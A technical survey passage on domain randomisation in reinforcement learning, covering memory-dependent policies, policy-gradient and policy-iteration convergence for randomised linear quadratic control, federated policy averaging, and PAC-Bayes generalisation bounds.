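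Sometimes the state can serve as a partial memory. Suppose each payoff appears as the next state, "win" or "lose", and every episode starts in "lose". A memoryless policy can take action 1 first, then repeat it after a win and switch after a loss, so that its second step wins in both environments. The state is then "win" in both, so it no longer identifies the environment, and the policy has to test again on the third step. Alternating between tests and certain wins scores 3T/4 when T is even, which is the best a memoryless policy can do here, and its regret still grows linearly. If the policy also observes its previous action, it can score T − 1/2, because the action and its result together identify the environment.

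### Two unstable systems

In control problems, a policy without memory can fail completely. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider the system

x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t, with a = 1.1 or a = −1.1.

The controller must choose u_t to bring x back towards zero. Without control, x grows by 10% at every step, and if a is negative it also changes sign.

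A static linear controller sets u_t = k x_t, which gives x_{t+1} = (a + k) x_t. This is stable only if |a + k| < 1. For a = 1.1, k has to lie between −2.1 and −0.1, and for a = −1.1 it has to lie between 0.1 and 2.1. The ranges don't overlap, so every static linear controller is unstable in at least one environment. With random disturbances and a quadratic cost, its long-run average cost in that environment is infinite, and so is the weighted cost if both environments have positive probability.

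Now let the controller use only the previous state, with u_t = −0.21 x_{t−1}. The system becomes x_{t+1} = a x_t − 0.21 x_{t−1}, and its behaviour depends on the roots of

z² − a z + 0.21 = 0.

For a = 1.1, the roots are (1.1 ± √0.37)/2, or about 0.854 and 0.246. For a = −1.1, they are about −0.854 and −0.246. All four are smaller than 1 in absolute value, so the controller stabilises both systems. Any coefficient strictly between −1 and −0.1 would also work.

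The controller succeeds without estimating a. If a = 1.1, the previous state eventually has the same sign as the current one, so the control acts like a negative gain on the current state. If a = −1.1, the signs alternate, and the same formula acts like a positive gain.

More complicated families can need longer memories. Fujinami and colleagues sampled ten inverted pendulums, with masses and lengths drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 5. The cost began to fall substantially only once the controller used the current state and the four before it.

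Linear memory isn't always enough, however. Fujinami and colleagues also give the system x_{t+1} = x_t + b u_t + w_t, where b is 1.1 or −1.1 and w_t is noise, and state that no linear controller stabilises both cases, with or without memory. For a controller that adds up the last n states with gains K_0, …, K_{n−1}, a short argument shows why. The characteristic polynomial, whose roots must all lie inside the unit circle, is

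z^n − z^{n−1} − b(K_0 z^{n−1} + … + K_{n−1}).

At z = 1, the characteristic polynomial equals −b(K_0 + … + K_{n−1}). If the polynomial is stable, this value must be positive, because the polynomial is positive for large z and has no real root at 1 or above. But the value changes sign with b, so the same gains can't stabilize both environments. A nonlinear policy can apply a few pushes, observe which way x tends to move, and then choose the sign of its gain.

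### A guarantee for domain randomisation with memory

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) began the theory of domain randomisation as a latent MDP in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*. They assume that the real system belongs to a known family of environments with the same rewards, between 0 and 1 per step, but different transitions. They also assume that training weights every environment equally and returns the exact best history-dependent policy. There are then no optimisation or sampling errors, and the remaining loss comes from not knowing which environment is the real one.

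Chen and colleagues also assume that mistakes are reversible, meaning that in every environment, some policy can travel from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Without this condition, memory may be useless. For example, each environment might have M doors, only one of which leads to a permanent reward, with a different winning door in each environment. The first choice shows whether the door was right, but the policy can't go back. With probability 1 − 1/M, it chooses a wrong door and earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

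For a family of M environments with S states and episodes of T steps, the bounds on the sim-to-real gap are as follows, up to constant factors:

| Case | Gap |
|---|---|
| Separated environments | at most D M³ log(MT) log²(SMT/δ) / δ⁴ |
| No separation | at most D √(M³ T log(MT)) |
| Lower bound for any history-dependent policy, on some family | at least √(DMT) |

Environments are "separated" if every pair has at least one state and action where the probabilities of the next state differ by a total of at least δ. A policy can then identify the environment and act optimally for the rest of the episode, so the gap grows only with powers of log T. Fickinger and colleagues state a tighter bound for this case, of order M³ log(MT), omitting factors other than M and T.

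The proof compares the trained policy with a simpler reference policy. Suppose the reference policy loses at most C in every environment compared with the best policy there. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C. No loss can be negative, so with M equally weighted environments, the loss in any one of them is at most MC. With unequal weights, the loss in environment m is at most C/w_m, where w_m is its weight, so the guarantee is weak for environments that are unlikely under the training distribution.

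For separated environments, the reference policy visits the states and actions that distinguish them, eliminates candidates until one remains, and then follows the best policy for it. Without separation, two environments may be too similar to tell apart. The reference policy then acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment still consistent with the data, and switches to another when the data contradict that choice.

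Without separation, the gap grows like √T, apart from the logarithm, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. The lower bound also grows like √T, so the dependence on T is nearly the best possible, although the dependence on M may not be. But the upper bound is of little use for ordinary episodes, because with M = 10, D = 10 and a constant factor of 1, it drops below the trivial limit of T only after about 1.7 million steps.

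These guarantees require a policy with memory. The win-or-lose version of the swapped payoffs meets all of Chen and colleagues' assumptions, with M = 2, D = 1 and δ = 2. On average, a policy with memory earns only 1/2 less than the best policy for a known environment, while the best memoryless policy earns T/4 less.

A policy with memory won't necessarily look for the evidence it needs. Chen and colleagues construct a family of 4T + 5 environments with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 1 in one environment and less than 1/4 in all the others, where trying it once sacrifices more than 1/4. The gain from trying it is at most T/2 with probability 1/(4T + 5), which averages less than 1/8, so the Bayes-optimal policy never tries it. If the exception is the real environment, the policy gets T/2 less reward than it could have.

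The same difficulty arises for infinite families, where the chance of drawing exactly the real environment can be zero. Chen and colleagues therefore require the trained policy's return to vary smoothly near the real environment. In their bound, the probability of drawing a nearby environment replaces 1/M.

### Memory in trained policies

In practice, designers usually train a neural network to use the history instead of solving the belief problem. One option is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) trains such networks by drawing a task, running several episodes of it without clearing the internal state, and maximising the total return. The parameters stay fixed during those episodes, so the network can adapt only through its internal state.

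Another method adds a context estimator, a network that takes recent transitions and outputs a description of the environment for the policy to use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the estimator can help within the first episode only if the history it needs is shorter than the episode.

Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, compared context estimators with ordinary domain randomisation. Their baseline policy trained on the same randomised environments but observed only the current state. They trained the estimators to predict the simulator's true parameters, to help predict the next state, or to reduce the policy's own training loss. The policies with estimators outperformed the baseline on a simulated control benchmark and on a box-pushing task with a real Franka robot arm. No single method of training the estimator was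 best everywhere. The estimators output a single estimate rather than a belief, so the policy gets no explicit measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) reports gains over policies without context, the largest being 96.4%. In *VIRAL* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to walk and handle objects using camera images, policies with a history consistently beat a policy that used a single step, and longer histories helped further. The camera doesn't show everything about the robot's surroundings, so some of that advantage may come from filling in missing observations rather than identifying the environment.

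Some tasks need little memory. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) replaced a recurrent policy with a non-recurrent one. Walking took only 3% to 7% more energy, and the robot followed speed commands about as well. But when the training also rewarded natural-looking motion, the non-recurrent policy got stuck in over 85% of tests, compared with under 20% for the recurrent one. The paper attributes this difference to coordinating movements over time, which is a separate use of memory from identifying an environment.

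An experiment in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) isolates the use of memory for missing observations. A simulated air-hockey robot had to defend its goal while puck tracking failed for 400 milliseconds. A recurrent policy saved 96.0% of shots, but only 50.2% when the researchers reset its internal state at the start of each failure. Resetting the state midway through an episode with full observations would test more directly how much a domain-randomised policy relies on what it has learned about its environment.

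## When does gradient training on a known distribution find the best policy?

CADP works with tables and needs every transition probability. A robot simulator usually has continuous states and only generates episodes, so designers give the policy a fixed number of adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and improve them by gradient ascent on the weighted objective. Each round of training has three steps:

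1. Draw a batch of environments from the distribution and run the current policy for an episode in each.
2. Use each episode to estimate the gradient of the return in its environment.
3. Average the estimates and move θ a short distance in that direction.

The average is an unbiased estimate because the gradient of Σ_m w_m J_m(θ) is Σ_m w_m ∇J_m(θ). REINFORCE, the simplest estimator, multiplies an episode's total reward by the sum of ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) over its steps. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so they don't appear in this estimator, and the simulator only has to produce episodes.

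### Convergence to a stationary point

*A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient* (Yuan, Gower and Lazaric, 2022) studies this kind of training in one environment. It assumes that the return is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance θ moves. With exact gradients, finding a policy where the gradient's length is at most ε takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². With gradients estimated from episodes, it takes about 1/ε⁴ simulated steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

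The result carries over to a weighted objective. For a broad class of policies, Yuan and colleagues show that

L = R_max (G² + F) / (1 − γ)²

is large enough. Here R_max is the largest absolute reward, γ is the discount factor, and G and F limit how fast the policy's log-probabilities change with θ. Transition probabilities don't appear in the formula, so the same L works for every environment and for any weighted average of them. The same is true of their limit on the noise in the gradient estimates, so drawing a new environment for each episode doesn't weaken it. Training therefore approaches a stationary point however different the environments are.

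A guarantee about the best policy needs gradient dominance as well. One form is

J* − J(θ) ≤ C ‖∇J(θ)‖,

where J* is the best return in the policy class and C is a constant. A policy with zero gradient must then be optimal. If this holds, at least approximately, Yuan and colleagues show that training gets within about ε of the best return after roughly 1/ε³ simulated steps. Researchers have proved forms of gradient dominance for several kinds of single-environment problem, including tabular policies and linear quadratic control.

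### Why averaging can break gradient dominance

The gradient of an average over environments can be zero because the environments' gradients cancel, even when each of them is large. Gradient dominance in each environment therefore does not imply gradient dominance for the average.

The two-room problem used earlier to define a stationary point can show this, after a small change. Turning right in both rooms pays 11 in one environment, and turning left in both pays 8 in the other. In the original version, each environment has a bad stationary point even on its own: a policy that always turns the wrong way gains nothing by correcting one turn. The usual remedy in a single environment is to start some episodes in later states. Suppose that one episode in ten starts in the second room. If p and q are the probabilities of turning right in the two rooms, the returns become

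11q(0.9p + 0.1) and 8(1 − q)(1 − 0.9p).

Neither environment now has a bad stationary point. In the first, for example, raising q always helps, and raising p helps as soon as q is positive. But with equal weights, the average is

5.5q(0.9p + 0.1) + 4(1 − q)(1 − 0.9p).

At p = q = 0, this score falls at a rate of 3.6 as p increases and 3.45 as q increases. Gradient training therefore stays at a score of 4, although always turning right scores 5.5. The two-step problem where CADP got stuck has a similar local maximum.

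Adding starting states can also change which policy is best when there are several environments. In a single MDP, one policy is optimal from every starting state, so the designer can train from convenient states without changing the answer. But Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* that the shared policy with the best average performance across environments can depend on where episodes start.

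### A global theorem for linear control

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, gave the first proof that policy gradient can reach the best controller for a randomised version of it. Each environment i is a system

x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + B_i u_t + w_t,

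where x_t is the state, u_t is the control and w_t is random noise with the identity matrix as its covariance. A static controller sets u_t = K x_t. Its cost J_i(K) is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀu per step, where Q − I has no negative eigenvalues.

The domain-randomised objective is the average of this cost over the distribution of systems. The theorem replaces the distribution with M sampled systems, and the next section covers the error from doing so. The sample-average objective and the update are

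J_SA(K) = (1/M) Σ_i J_i(K),

K ← K − (α/M) Σ_i ∇J_i(K),

with a minus sign because the aim is to minimise a cost. The gradient has an exact formula,

∇J_i(K) = 2[(I + B_iᵀP_iB_i)K + B_iᵀP_iA_i] Σ_i,

where Σ_i is the long-run covariance of the state under K, and P_i gives the future cost from each state. Both are finite only if K stabilises system i, which means that every eigenvalue of A_i + B_iK is below 1 in absolute value.

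For a single system, Fazel and colleagues had already proved gradient dominance:

J(K) − J(K*) ≤ ‖Σ(K*)‖ ‖∇J(K)‖².

Applying the same algebra to several systems, Fujinami and colleagues get

J_SA(K) − J_SA(K*) ≤ ‖(1/M) Σ_i ∇J_i(K) Σ_i(K)⁻¹ Σ_i(K*)‖².

This multiplies each system's gradient by a different matrix, so gradients that cancel in the ordinary average may not cancel here. Separating the ordinary gradient from the rest gives an approximate form of gradient dominance,

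J_SA(K) − J_SA(K*) ≤ 2(‖∇J_SA(K)‖² + ‖R(K)‖²),

with the remainder

R(K) = (1/M) Σ_i ∇J_i(K) Σ_i(K)⁻¹ [Σ_i(K*) − Σ_i(K)].

If all M systems are identical, the remainder is the average gradient times a matrix, so it is zero whenever the gradient is zero. If the systems differ, the remainder can be positive at a stationary point, and the inequality then allows that point to be far from optimal. The proof therefore has to show that the remainder is small. If ‖R(K)‖² is at most a quarter of the gap J_SA(K) − J_SA(K*), then the gap is at most 4‖∇J_SA(K)‖², and a small gradient again implies a nearly optimal controller.

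Fujinami and colleagues prove this for controllers with a small enough gradient, provided that every two systems in the distribution satisfy

‖[A_i B_i] − [A_j B_j]‖ ≤ 1 / (5 × 10⁵ · τ_B · tr(P)^{11/2}).

Here τ_B is the larger of 1 and the largest norm of any B_i. P is the cost matrix of a system under its own best controller, and tr(P) is the sum of P's diagonal entries. The inequality must hold for the P of every system in the distribution.

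Training must also start from a controller K₀ that stabilises all the sampled systems and costs at most 8 times the minimum. With a step size of 1/L, some controller along the way is then within ε of the best average cost after

2L J_SA(K₀) · max{1/ε, 64 τ_B J_SA(K₀)}

updates. The cost tends to infinity as K approaches the edge of the set of stabilising controllers, so short enough downhill steps never leave that set. This part of the proof works for any jointly stabilisable systems and guarantees a stationary point. The limit on their differences is needed only to show that the stationary point is optimal.

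### How strict the condition is

With τ_B = 1 and tr(P) = 2, the systems may differ by only about 4.4 × 10⁻⁸. No system with two state variables can have a looser limit, because the assumption on Q makes tr(P) at least 2. Doubling tr(P) makes the limit about 45 times smaller.

In their main experiment, Fujinami and colleagues used an inverted pendulum with

A = [1, 0.01; 0.1/ℓ, 1] and B = [0; 0.01/(mℓ²)],

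where a semicolon separates the rows. They drew the mass m and length ℓ uniformly between 0.75 and 1.25. The two most different pendulums in this range are about 0.056 apart, more than a million times the loosest possible limit. The true limit is much smaller still. For a pendulum with m = ℓ = 1 and Q = I, tr(P) is roughly 7,000, which gives a limit of around 10⁻²⁷. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't even represent such a small difference between two numbers near 1.

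Fujinami and colleagues ran the training with 10, 20 and 500 sampled systems, using 100 random seeds, and it still converged to the best sample-average controller. They found no case in which large differences between the systems prevented convergence, except when no single controller could stabilise all of them. They expect that a weaker condition would suffice, but don't know whether some limit is unavoidable.

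With one state variable and one control, no limit is needed. For the system x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t with gain k, let c = a + bk. If the state cost is q x², the long-run cost is

(q + k²)/(1 − c²) = −1/b² + C₁/(1 − c) + C₂/(1 + c),

where C₁ = (q + (1 − a)²/b²)/2 and C₂ = (q + (1 + a)²/b²)/2. Both constants are positive, so the cost is convex in c between −1 and 1, and therefore convex in k. The gains that stabilise every system form an interval, and the average cost is convex on it. A stationary point must then be the global minimum. With b = 1, for example, this covers a = 0.2 and a = 1.8, which share the stabilising gains between −1.2 and −0.8. The argument doesn't extend directly to more state variables, because the set of stabilising controllers can then be non-convex.

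The theorem assumes that training uses the same M systems throughout, whereas domain randomisation usually draws new ones. Fujinami and colleagues also tried drawing one new pendulum per update and reached about the same cost as with 500 fixed systems, but they had no proof of convergence. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* proves that training on fresh draws converges to within ε of the minimum cost. In its experiments, fresh draws also gave better controllers than a fixed set of systems, with less variation between runs. But the proof again requires the systems to be very similar, and the paper calls its conditions "very restrictive".

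### Finding a first controller

Gradient training can't start from a controller that leaves one of the sampled systems unstable, because the average cost is then infinite. Fujinami and colleagues solve this with discount annealing, which starts with an easier problem and gradually turns it into the original one. In the easier problem, every A_i and B_i is multiplied by √γ for some γ below 1, which is equivalent to discounting the cost at step t by γ^t. With a small enough γ, even the controller K = 0 has a finite cost.

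Take the systems with a = 0.2 and a = 1.8 again, and let q = 1. With no control, the state grows by 80% per step in the second one. At γ = 0.288, the scaled coefficients are about 0.11 and 0.97, so both scaled systems are stable, and their average cost is just under 8. If d is the number of state variables, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Set K = 0 and find the largest γ for which the average cost is at most 8d.
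2. Run gradient descent at this γ until the cost is within d of the minimum.
3. Raise γ until the cost of the current controller is between 2.5 and 4 times as high, or until γ reaches 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until γ = 1, then run gradient descent to the accuracy wanted.

After each increase in γ, the controller's cost is still at most 8 times the minimum, as the theorem requires. The minimum cost is always at least d, so step 2 brings the controller's cost to at most twice the minimum. Step 3 then multiplies that cost by at most 4, and the minimum can't fall as γ rises.

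If the systems are as similar as the theorem requires, the number of rounds is at most 1024 J_SA(K*)⁴ log(1/γ₀), where γ₀ is the first value of γ. For a minimum cost of 2 and γ₀ = 0.5, this bound is about 11,000 rounds. In the pendulum experiments, Fujinami and colleagues used only 20 gradient steps per value of γ instead of running the test in step 2.

### Controllers with memory

A static controller can't handle every family that a controller with memory can, as the systems with a = ±1.1 showed. In September 2026, Fujinami and colleagues extended the convergence theorem to controllers of the form

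u_t = K₀x_t + K₁x_{t−1} + … + K_{H−1}x_{t−H+1},

which use the last H states. Stacking those states into one long vector turns this into a static controller for a larger system. However, the old proof no longer works for that system, because the noise affects only the newest state in the stack, and the state cost counts only that one. The new proof rewrites the cost over blocks of H steps, which spreads the noise and the cost over the whole stack.

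The theorem again needs a starting controller that stabilises every sampled system and costs at most 8 times the minimum. The systems must also be closer together than a limit that depends on H, on τ_B and on J̄, the highest cost of any system under its own best controller. Gradient descent then converges to the best controller with memory H, but the guarantee weakens quickly as H grows. The number of updates in the theorem is at least proportional to 1/(c̄ε), where

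c̄ = 1 / [Σ_{h=0}^{H−1} (32HJ̄)^{h/2}]².

For J̄ = 2, 1/c̄ is 1 when H = 1, about 150 when H = 2, and about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ when H = 5.

The limit on the differences also becomes tighter as H grows, although a longer memory can help a controller stabilise more varied systems. The theorem therefore covers the families in which memory helps least. For a single system, the best controller with memory is the best static controller, with zero weight on all earlier states. For nearly identical systems, memory can reduce the cost only slightly. The systems with a = ±1.1 differ by 2.2, which is far too much for the theorem to apply.

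The designer also has to choose H. Fujinami and colleagues start with H = 1 and run discount annealing. If γ almost stops rising before it reaches 1, they add one more past state, reset the controller to zero and start annealing again. They used this method for the ten varied pendulums in the previous section. The search may never end, because some families have no stabilising linear controller. For three or more systems, no algorithm can always determine how much memory is enough.

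Fujinami and colleagues also compared this type of controller with a more general linear controller that keeps its own internal state. For the systems with a = ±2, the controller that used the last five states reached a lower cost in fewer iterations, and training the general controller was unstable. The general class contains every controller of the simpler type, so the general controller did worse because it is harder to optimise.

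### Policy iteration

Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, replace the gradient step with a more ambitious update. They calculate P_i and Σ_i for the current controller, hold these matrices fixed, and find the controller K̂ that solves

Σ_i [(R + B_iᵀP_iB_i)K̂ + B_iᵀP_iA_i] Σ_i = 0,

where the first Σ_i is a sum over the systems, the last is a covariance matrix, and R is the matrix of control costs. For one system, the covariance cancels and leaves the classical policy-iteration formula. With several systems, it gives more weight to those whose states vary more under the current controller. CADP's policy-dependent weights do a similar job.

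Moving all the way to K̂ can make the controller worse. For the systems with a = 0.2 and a = 1.8, unit costs and a current gain of −1, the average cost is 5.56. The update gives a gain of about −0.85, which still stabilises both systems but raises the cost to about 10.7. Moving only a tenth of the way lowers the cost to 5.50. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie therefore use

K ← K + α(K̂ − K),

with a step size α small enough to keep every system stable and lower the average cost.

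They prove that such a step size exists whenever the current controller stabilises all the sampled systems and isn't already stationary. If the cost is also smooth on a closed and bounded set of stabilising controllers, the gradient tends to zero, and every limit point of the sequence is stationary. If gradient dominance also holds on the whole set, the method converges to the global minimum, and each update removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.

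This last result assumes gradient dominance, which is hard to prove. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie cite the 2025 theorem as evidence that gradient dominance holds for moderately different systems, but the theorem proves it only for nearly identical ones, and only where the gradient is already small. Policy iteration is therefore another way to optimise the same objective, but it does not guarantee a global optimum for any more families of systems.

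On 50 sampled pendulums with masses and lengths varying by up to 25%, policy iteration moved almost straight to the best controller from one starting point. From another, close to the edge of the set of stabilising controllers, it first moved away from the edge and then turned towards the best controller. A separate grid search over the two gains had already located the best controller, so the experiment tests whether policy iteration converges to the global optimum on this problem.

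### Averaging separately trained policies

In federated reinforcement learning, each agent trains in its own environment, and the agents share value tables or policies but not their recorded experience. Jin and colleagues study n agents with the same rewards but different transition probabilities. Their two algorithms, QAvg and PAvg, look similar but converge to different results.

In QAvg, each agent keeps a table Q(s, a) of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. It updates the table E times, using its own environment's transition probabilities. A server then averages the n tables and sends the result back. With E = 1, the agents all hold the same table Q before each update, and the average of their targets is

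r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P̄(s′ | s, a) max_{a′} Q(s′, a′),

where P̄ is the average of their transition probabilities. QAvg therefore solves the averaged model, and Jin and colleagues prove that the limit is the same for any finite E. The error after t updates is at most 16γE/[(1 − γ)³(t + E)].

More training can't remove the error of the averaged model. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, where only two successes in a row earn the reward, QAvg would wrongly settle on the safe option when there is little discounting. Jin and colleagues limit the difference between a policy's average value and its value in the averaged model to

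γκ₁/(1 − γ)²,

where κ₁ adds up how far each environment's transition probabilities are from the average. Applying this to QAvg's policy and to the best shared policy gives a maximum loss of 2γκ₁/(1 − γ)². If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no loss can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the guarantee is informative only when κ₁ is below about 0.005.

Jin and colleagues also claim that the averaged model never overvalues a policy, which would mean QAvg maximises a lower bound on the real objective. The earlier example in which one success in ten tries is enough contradicts that claim, but the limit based on κ₁ doesn't depend on it.

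PAvg averages policies instead of values. Each agent takes E gradient steps on its own return, and the server then averages the action probabilities. With E = 1, this is ordinary gradient ascent on the weighted objective, with a correction that keeps the probabilities valid, so PAvg doesn't inherit QAvg's error about repeated attempts. After T iterations, the best policy found is worth at least the optimum minus

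c(κ₂ + 1/√T),

where c contains constants and logarithms, and κ₂ is the largest average distance, over all policies, between the environments' gradients and their mean. The second term shrinks with training, but the first remains.

Gradient dominance explains why κ₂ appears. Leaving aside the constraints on probabilities, suppose that J_i* − J_i(π) ≤ C‖∇J_i(π)‖ in every environment, where J_i* is the best return there. Each environment's gradient is at most as long as the average gradient plus its distance from that average. Averaging over the environments gives

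(1/n) Σ_i [J_i* − J_i(π)] ≤ C(‖∇J(π)‖ + κ₂).

At a stationary point, the loss is therefore at most Cκ₂. This bound holds however much the environments differ, but it grows as they differ more. The LQR theorem guarantees zero loss, but only when the systems are almost identical.

Jin and colleagues tested both algorithms on tabular problems, using copies of a central environment that they made increasingly different. On random MDPs, QAvg's score fell from 35.42 with identical environments to 33.29 with the largest differences, a loss of about 6%. On a gridworld with wind, it fell only from 133.97 to 133.65, while the version of PAvg that projects its probabilities back into the valid range fell from 119.97 to 103.53. They measured every score in the central environment because finding the best shared policy was intractable. The results therefore show how much training on varied copies hurts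 performance in that environment, but not how much is lost on the weighted objective.

The number of local updates, E, affected the two algorithms as the theory predicts. On the windy gridworld, QAvg scored 129.55 at every finite E tested, from 1 to 16. Projected PAvg's score rose from 122.08 at E = 1 to 126.03 at E = 8, but was only 90.92 when the agents never shared their policies.

Jin and colleagues also averaged the parameters of neural networks trained on simulated poles and legged robots of different sizes. The shared networks outperformed independently trained ones in both the training environments and new ones. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most convergence analyses in this area still assume a tabular setting, and leaves open the conditions under which neural networks would converge.

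## How many sampled environments can stand in for an unknown distribution?

The convergence theorems for linear control are about the best controller for M sampled systems, but a designer usually wants a policy for systems that training never used. Suppose nobody can write down the distribution p, but someone can collect N independent draws from it, such as N warehouse layouts or N objects to grasp. Training then maximises the sample-average objective

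J_p̂(π) = (1/N) Σ_i J_i(π),

while the policy's expected return in a new environment is J_p(π). The difference J_p̂(π) − J_p(π) is the generalisation gap. Unless stated otherwise, returns in this section lie between 0 and 1.

### The basic count

If the designer fixes a policy before looking at the sample, its N returns are independent numbers with mean J_p(π). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such numbers can stray:

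P(|J_p̂(π) − J_p(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this is 3.689/0.005, or about 738 environments. N doesn't depend on the number of states, the length of the episodes or the number of possible environments. One episode per environment is enough, because the episodes' returns are also independent and their mean is the policy's average return over the distribution. Running 738 episodes in a single environment measures only the return in that environment.

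Training breaks the assumption of a fixed policy, because it picks a policy for doing well on the sample. The usual remedy is to make the estimate accurate for every policy in the class at once. With L policies, the chance that at least one estimate is off by ε or more is at most L times the chance for one policy, so

N = ln(2L/δ)/(2ε²).

| Policy class | Number of policies | Environments for error 0.05 at 95% confidence |
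|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy | 1 | 738 |
| Saved versions from one training run | 100 | about 1,660 |
| A large finite class | 1,000,000 | about 3,500 |
| Deterministic tables, 4 states, 4 actions, 4 steps | 4^16 | about 5,200 |
| Deterministic tables, 20 states, 2 actions, 50 steps | 2^1000 | about 139,000 |

The earlier formula for the three errors counts the sampling error twice, so the policy with the best average on the sampled environments can be up to 0.1 worse than the best policy in the class. Reducing this maximum gap to 0.05 takes four times as many environments.

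The last row has the dimensions of Su and Petrik's Riverswim problem, where CADP came close to the oracle after training on only 100 environments. The count in that row is much larger than 100 because it covers every possible table and every possible distribution, including ones where the training environments give almost no information about the rest. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) points out that generalising from a few environments is impossible without enough structure or prior information.

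### Why the training curve can't reveal the gap

Suppose each of a million policies succeeds in a random half of all environments, independently of the others. Every policy then has a true return of 0.5, but on a sample of 100 environments the best of them will typically succeed in about 74. If training found this policy, its measured return would be 0.74, the same as for a policy that succeeds in 74% of all environments. The formula for a million policies allows an error of 0.30 at this sample size, which isn't much larger than the actual error of about 0.24.

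A policy can also memorise its training environments. If every training maze has a different wall colour, a large network can learn a separate route for each colour and score perfectly without learning to navigate. A policy that has learned to navigate also scores perfectly on these mazes, so distinguishing the two requires testing them on new mazes.

In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training performance on simulated control tasks rose steadily, while performance on unseen environments stayed lower. The unseen environments had modified physical parameters, so some of the gap may come from a change in the distribution rather than from a small sample.

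To measure a policy's performance, a designer can hold out 738 environments from training and test one finished policy on them, which gives the guarantee in the first row of the table. If the designer uses those environments to choose among 100 saved versions of the policy, that choice is a form of training, and the second row applies instead.

### PAC-Bayes control

The count for L policies treats a policy that the designer expected to work in the same way as one that nobody would have guessed. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead depend on how far training moves from an initial guess. *PAC-Bayes Control* applies them to robots. The designer first chooses a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies, without looking at the training environments. Training then produces another distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P. If costs lie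 between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

C_p(P) ≤ C_p̂(P) + √{[KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N)},

where C_p̂ is the average cost in the N training environments and C_p is the expected cost in a new one. The bound holds for every P at once, including one that training chose using the sample. The prior doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one makes the KL term large.

With a uniform prior over a million policies, the KL divergence is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, when all the probability is on one policy, but only ln 10, or about 2.3, when it is spread evenly over the best 100,000. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, therefore suggests that the approach helps most when the policy class is large but the good policies lie close together.

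Training minimises the right-hand side of the bound. With a finite list of policies, the designer simulates each one in every training environment, then solves a convex optimisation problem to find the probability of each. For policies with continuous parameters, P is a normal distribution with a mean and a variance for each parameter. Each gradient step draws a policy from P, estimates the bound, and adjusts the means and variances. The collision cost is all-or-nothing, so it has no useful gradient, and the robot experiments used the distance to the nearest obstacle as a smooth substitute during training. The final guarantee uses the real collision cost and a tighter version of the bound.

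The main test was a simulated ground vehicle that drives at a fixed speed among 20 to 40 cylinders and steers using 20 distance readings. It fails if it hits anything within 100 steps. In the first experiment, the class contained 50 policies, and the guarantees held with 99% confidence:

| Training environments | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed success rate | 82.2% | 86.5% | 87.9% | 90.4% |
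| Estimated true success rate | 91.3% | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.7% |

The true success rate hardly changed, so the extra environments improved the guarantee but not the policy. The bound implies that the collision rate on the 100 training environments was below 5%, although the true rate was 8.7%.

The 77.6% figure comes from a second experiment, also with 100 training environments, in which the policy had ten continuous parameters. Its true success rate was about 92.5%, slightly higher than that of the 50-policy class, even though its guarantee was weaker. With 100 environments and 99% confidence, no policy could have received a guarantee above 92.7%, even if it had never collided in training and P had stayed equal to the prior.

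*PAC-Bayes Control* also trained a neural network to grasp objects, with a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% from 2,000 training objects. For a small drone, 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and the guarantee covers only the simulated distribution.

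All these bounds treat environments as independent draws. Successive steps within one environment are not independent, and *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that accounts for this through the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the state to stop depending on where the process started. The paper uses the bound as a training objective and reports informative guarantees on continuous control tasks. The bound does not address the error that comes from sampling too few environments.

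### Sampled systems in linear control

In their 2025 paper, Fujinami and colleagues combine their convergence theorem with Hoeffding's inequality. Let K̃ be the controller that training finds, K* the best controller for the full distribution, and J° the cost of any one system under its own best controller. If the systems meet the strict similarity condition in the previous section, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

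J_p(K̃) − J_p(K*) ≤ ε + 200 √[(J°/M) ln(2/δ)],

where ε is the optimisation error and M the number of sampled systems.

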